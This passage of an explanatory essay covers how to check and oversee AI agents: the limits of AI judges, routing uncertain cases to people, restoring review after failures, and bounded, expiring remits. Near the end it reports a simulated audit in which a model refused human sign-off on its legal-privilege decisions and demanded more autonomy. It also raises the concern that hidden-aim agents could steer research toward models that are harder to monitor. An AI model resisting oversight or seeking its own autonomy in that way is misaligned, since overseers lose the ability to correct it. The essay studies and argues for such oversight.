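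*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no such correction can eliminate more than half of the human grades otherwise needed, however many AI verdicts there are. In the paper's experiments, larger savings occurred only when leading models judged much weaker ones. A company using the newest agent will probably not have a much better model to judge it, so it should expect to keep paying for human grades. However, the number of grades it needs for a given precision does not grow with the number of fixes.

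The company needs a fresh human sample whenever the agent changes, because the old correction can mislead. The earlier judge passed 95% of good fixes and 30% of bad ones when 90% of the fixes were good. If only 85% of a new agent's fixes are good, and its bad fixes are subtler so that the judge passes 60% of them, the judge will pass 0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.60, or 89.75%, of the new agent's work. Using the old error rates, the company would estimate that (0.8975 − 0.30)/(0.95 − 0.30), or 92%, of the new fixes are good, and would conclude that quality had improved when it had fallen from 90% to 85%.

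Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal like this in real data. On biology questions, the judges were much better at telling right answers from wrong for one model than for another, and applying a shared correction to both models ranked them in the wrong order with high apparent confidence. Better judges don't entirely avoid the problem. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, judges overrate models less accurate than themselves and underrate more accurate ones.

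### Sending uncertain cases to a person

Even if the company knows that 8% of fixes are bad, it still has to decide which ones to hold back. It could release only the fixes that the judge approves with high confidence and send the rest to an engineer. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) shows how to set the confidence threshold so that the error rate among accepted cases has a guaranteed limit.

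People first grade a random sample of cases, called the calibration set, which is used to set the threshold. The company starts with a very high threshold, counts the judge's errors among the cases above it, and calculates how high the true error rate could plausibly be. If that upper limit is within the target, the company lowers the threshold and repeats the process. It stops when a threshold fails and uses the one before it. The following example has 500 graded cases and a target error rate of at most 10%, which the company wants to be 90% confident of meeting.

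| Confidence threshold | Cases above it | Judge's errors | Observed error rate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 120 | 5 | 4.2% | 7.6% |
| 0.90 | 200 | 13 | 6.5% | 9.3% |
| 0.85 | 260 | 22 | 8.5% | 11.1% |

The company would choose 0.90, so the judge would decide 40% of cases and engineers the other 60%. At 0.85 the observed error rate is still below 10%, but that could be luck. A stricter target needs more evidence. To guarantee an error rate of at most 1%, the company would need about 230 confident verdicts with no errors.

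Jung and colleagues tested the method on pairs of summaries, with a target of 90% agreement with people. A cheap model judged first and passed doubtful cases to stronger models. The method accepted a model's verdict in 55.7% of cases and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 runs. GPT-4 never met the target when it judged every case. Accepting only the verdicts to which GPT-4 gave a probability of at least 90% met the target in just 42% of runs, because GPT-4 was overconfident. Those judges are now old, but the method works with any judge that can give a confidence score.

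Later work has extended the method. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) lets the judge search the web before it abstains on a factual question, so it can decide more cases within the same error limit. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) covers choices among more than two answers by first narrowing them to a short list.

The guarantee does not always hold in tests. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) improved the confidence score and used newer models, with the same 90% target. Its method met the target in 94.8% of runs on one dataset but only 51.6% on another. A finite set of test cases can miss a target by chance, so these failures don't refute the theorem. But a company should test its threshold on new cases before relying on it.

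*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes this a formal step. Its procedure finds the policy that meets a reliability target with the least human review, freezes it, and tests it on cases that were not used to choose it. The paper applies the procedure to 16 AI systems that answered questions about patients' records, such as whether a patient's kidneys were injured after a scan. GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 72.5%. But to qualify at a 76% target, GPT-5.4 needed clinicians to review 39.2% of its answers, and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. Presumably, Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were wrong than GPT-5.4's was.

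At $15 a review, the difference would save $1,440 on every 1,000 cases, although the two systems look equal on a leaderboard. This kind of calculation can be done by replaying saved answers, so it depends on an assumption about how well people handle the cases they receive. If clinicians corrected only half the errors sent to them, both systems would need more review and might still miss the target.

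### Undoing mistakes and restoring review

A low error rate is much easier to accept if the company can undo the errors. If it can switch off a faulty display fix within ten minutes, L is small and even weak checks may be enough. But if a fix sends customers' invoices to the wrong people, the company can't recall them. For this reason, Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code treats some irreversible actions differently. It should never approve sending code or passwords to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

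The company also needs to measure what happens after release, for example by asking each customer whether the fault is gone and counting how many report it again.

Whatever replaces the person should make different mistakes from the agent. On one set of multiple-choice questions, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Hiding the test scenarios, as StrongDM does, doesn't prevent shared errors, so the company should test the judge on mistakes its agent has made.

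A pipeline that runs without human review also needs a trigger that brings review back. In the earlier example, all display fixes wait for an engineer once customers report faults in more than 2% of a week's fixes. Suppose the pipeline makes 200 display fixes a week and 1% are normally faulty. The trigger would go off by chance about one week in 20. If the fault rate rose to 4%, it would go off in the first week about 90% of the time. A lower trigger would catch smaller increases but waste more of the engineers' time.

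Auto mode in Claude Code has such a trigger. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, it can go back to asking the user to approve each action. The user may catch far fewer dangerous commands than the classifier does. Asking her may still help, because she can see from the series of blocks that something is wrong, and the programmers whom Dissanayake and colleagues studied caught half of the defects right after a visible failure. But restoring human review does little good if the reviewers are out of practice or have left the company. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends scheduled practice without the machine.

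The AI system should have no say in whether people resume reviewing its work. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) describes a simulated audit in which a model was deciding which documents in a legal case were privileged, meaning the other side had no right to see them. When its firm considered requiring human sign-off on every decision, the model refused to comply and asked for a written commitment to extend its autonomy. It argued that people already agreed with 99.1% of its decisions, that review would be slow, and that reviewers disagree with one another.

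Some of those arguments are reasonable, and a company might accept them from an outside expert. But disagreement on 0.9% of the case's 412,000 documents would affect about 3,700 of them, and the firm could not take back a privileged document once the other side had read it. The transcript shows why the switch has to work without the model's cooperation, though a single transcript doesn't show how often models behave this way.

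Finally, the company has to repeat its tests when something important changes. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) lists changes in an agent's tools, memory and workload, and in how several agents behave together. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) suggests reviews on a regular schedule and after incidents, updates or sudden shifts in performance. New kinds of users are also a reason to retest. If the accounting company starts selling to hospitals, 1,000 good fixes for small shops are only weak evidence that the pipeline can handle hospital billing.

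### Limits on what an agent may choose

A person can let an agent choose its tasks within limits. The company might let the agent decide which display and export bugs to fix, spend up to $2,000 a week on computing, and continue for 90 days. The spending limit alone would not be enough, because a change that costs $5 to write could delete every customer's invoices. The company therefore also has to forbid the agent from making that kind of change.

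OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, has similar rules. The assistant and the user must agree on which sub-goals it may pursue, how much time and money it may use, and when it must stop and ask. In one example, a user asks the assistant to book a business trip to London. Before starting, the assistant proposes a hotel area, a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour limit. Any agents the assistant delegates to must keep to the same terms. The document also warns against making the scope so narrow that users get into the habit of confirming everything.

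People must also be able to change the goal. Catalini and colleagues describe keeping an AI system in line with human intentions as ongoing maintenance rather than a one-time specification. Such maintenance requires a system that doesn't resist changes to its goal. OpenAI forbids its models from adopting their own aims, such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring computing power. *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that even benefiting humanity is the company's goal, which it doesn't want models to pursue autonomously.

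People should keep making some decisions, however good the agent's record is. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, give examples from AI companies: approving an expensive training run, releasing a model, and weakening the oversight of agents. Weakening oversight belongs on any such list because an agent that could relax its own supervision could remove every other limit. They report that people still make these decisions and set the broad direction of research. Below that level, AI is quickly taking over the direction of research. The share of Anthropic's AI research and development that its model Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

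They worry that an agent with hidden aims could steer research towards models that are harder to monitor. They don't report that this has happened, but it would be harder to notice than a bad line of code because each decision might look like a reasonable difference of opinion.

An agent's authority should also expire unless someone renews it. OpenAI's document requires every agreed remit to include a timer, and when it runs out, the assistant stops until someone confirms a new remit. With a 90-day limit, the abandoned bug pipeline that nobody knew how to turn off would have stopped by itself. People can start approving renewals without reading them, so the company could require whoever renews the remit to examine the latest audit and name some choices she would have made differently.

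People who never directed the agent need a way to object to its choices. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that when Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system, denied someone food at a ration shop, no identifiable person was effectively responsible. An objection is useful only if it reaches someone who understands the system and can change it. In the bug pipeline, a product manager could read the agent's lowest-ranked complaints each month to check whether it was neglecting a small group of customers.

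Organisations have tried something close to each of these conditions, though seldom with an agent that had much freedom to choose.

| Condition | Closest case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A limited remit and budget | Anthropic's shop | The agent kept to running a shop but at first lost money |
| Goals and limits that people can revise | Utah's agreement with Doctronic | The state dropped two drugs from the list |
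| Choices reserved to people | Release decisions at AI companies | People still make them, so there is no comparison yet |
| Expiry unless renewed | England's three-year permission for DERM | The three years have not ended |
| A way to object | Michigan's fraud findings | The state later reversed 85% of the computer's findings that nobody had appealed |

The Michigan result is the clearest, and it is a reason not to rely on objections alone. OpenAI's rules are not in the table because the company acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully follow them, and the rules document gives no figures on how well the limits work.

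### Why counting successes cannot certify a goal

The month-by-month trial described earlier could show that an agent is good at choosing bugs to fix. Like the rule of three, the trial needs many similar cases and agreement about what counts as a failure.

A choice of goals usually provides neither repeated trials nor an agreed measure of success. Suppose an accounting software company lets an agent decide whether to keep serving small customers or concentrate on large ones. The company may face that choice once in ten years. Even if 1,000 companies let agents decide and every one became more profitable, this would show only that the agents were good at raising profits. A shopkeeper who lost her accounting software as a result might count the same decisions as failures. Someone has to decide whether her loss matters, because more trials would not settle that.

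The company could instead ask people a year later whether they approve of the choice, but the choice affects who is left to ask. If the agent dropped the small customers, a survey of current customers would reach mostly large ones, who might be very happy with the choice.

No number of trials can certify a human board's goals either. A board has the authority to choose goals because the owners appointed it and can replace it. Giving that authority to a machine would be a decision about who should rule, and a good record at fixing bugs or earning profits is not enough to justify it.

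The agent could still help people choose. It might predict that dropping small customers would raise profit by 20% and leave 3,000 businesses looking for new software. The company can check how accurate the agent's earlier predictions were, and can try the plan for a limited period if the plan can be reversed. The company would still have to decide whether the extra profit justifies abandoning those customers.
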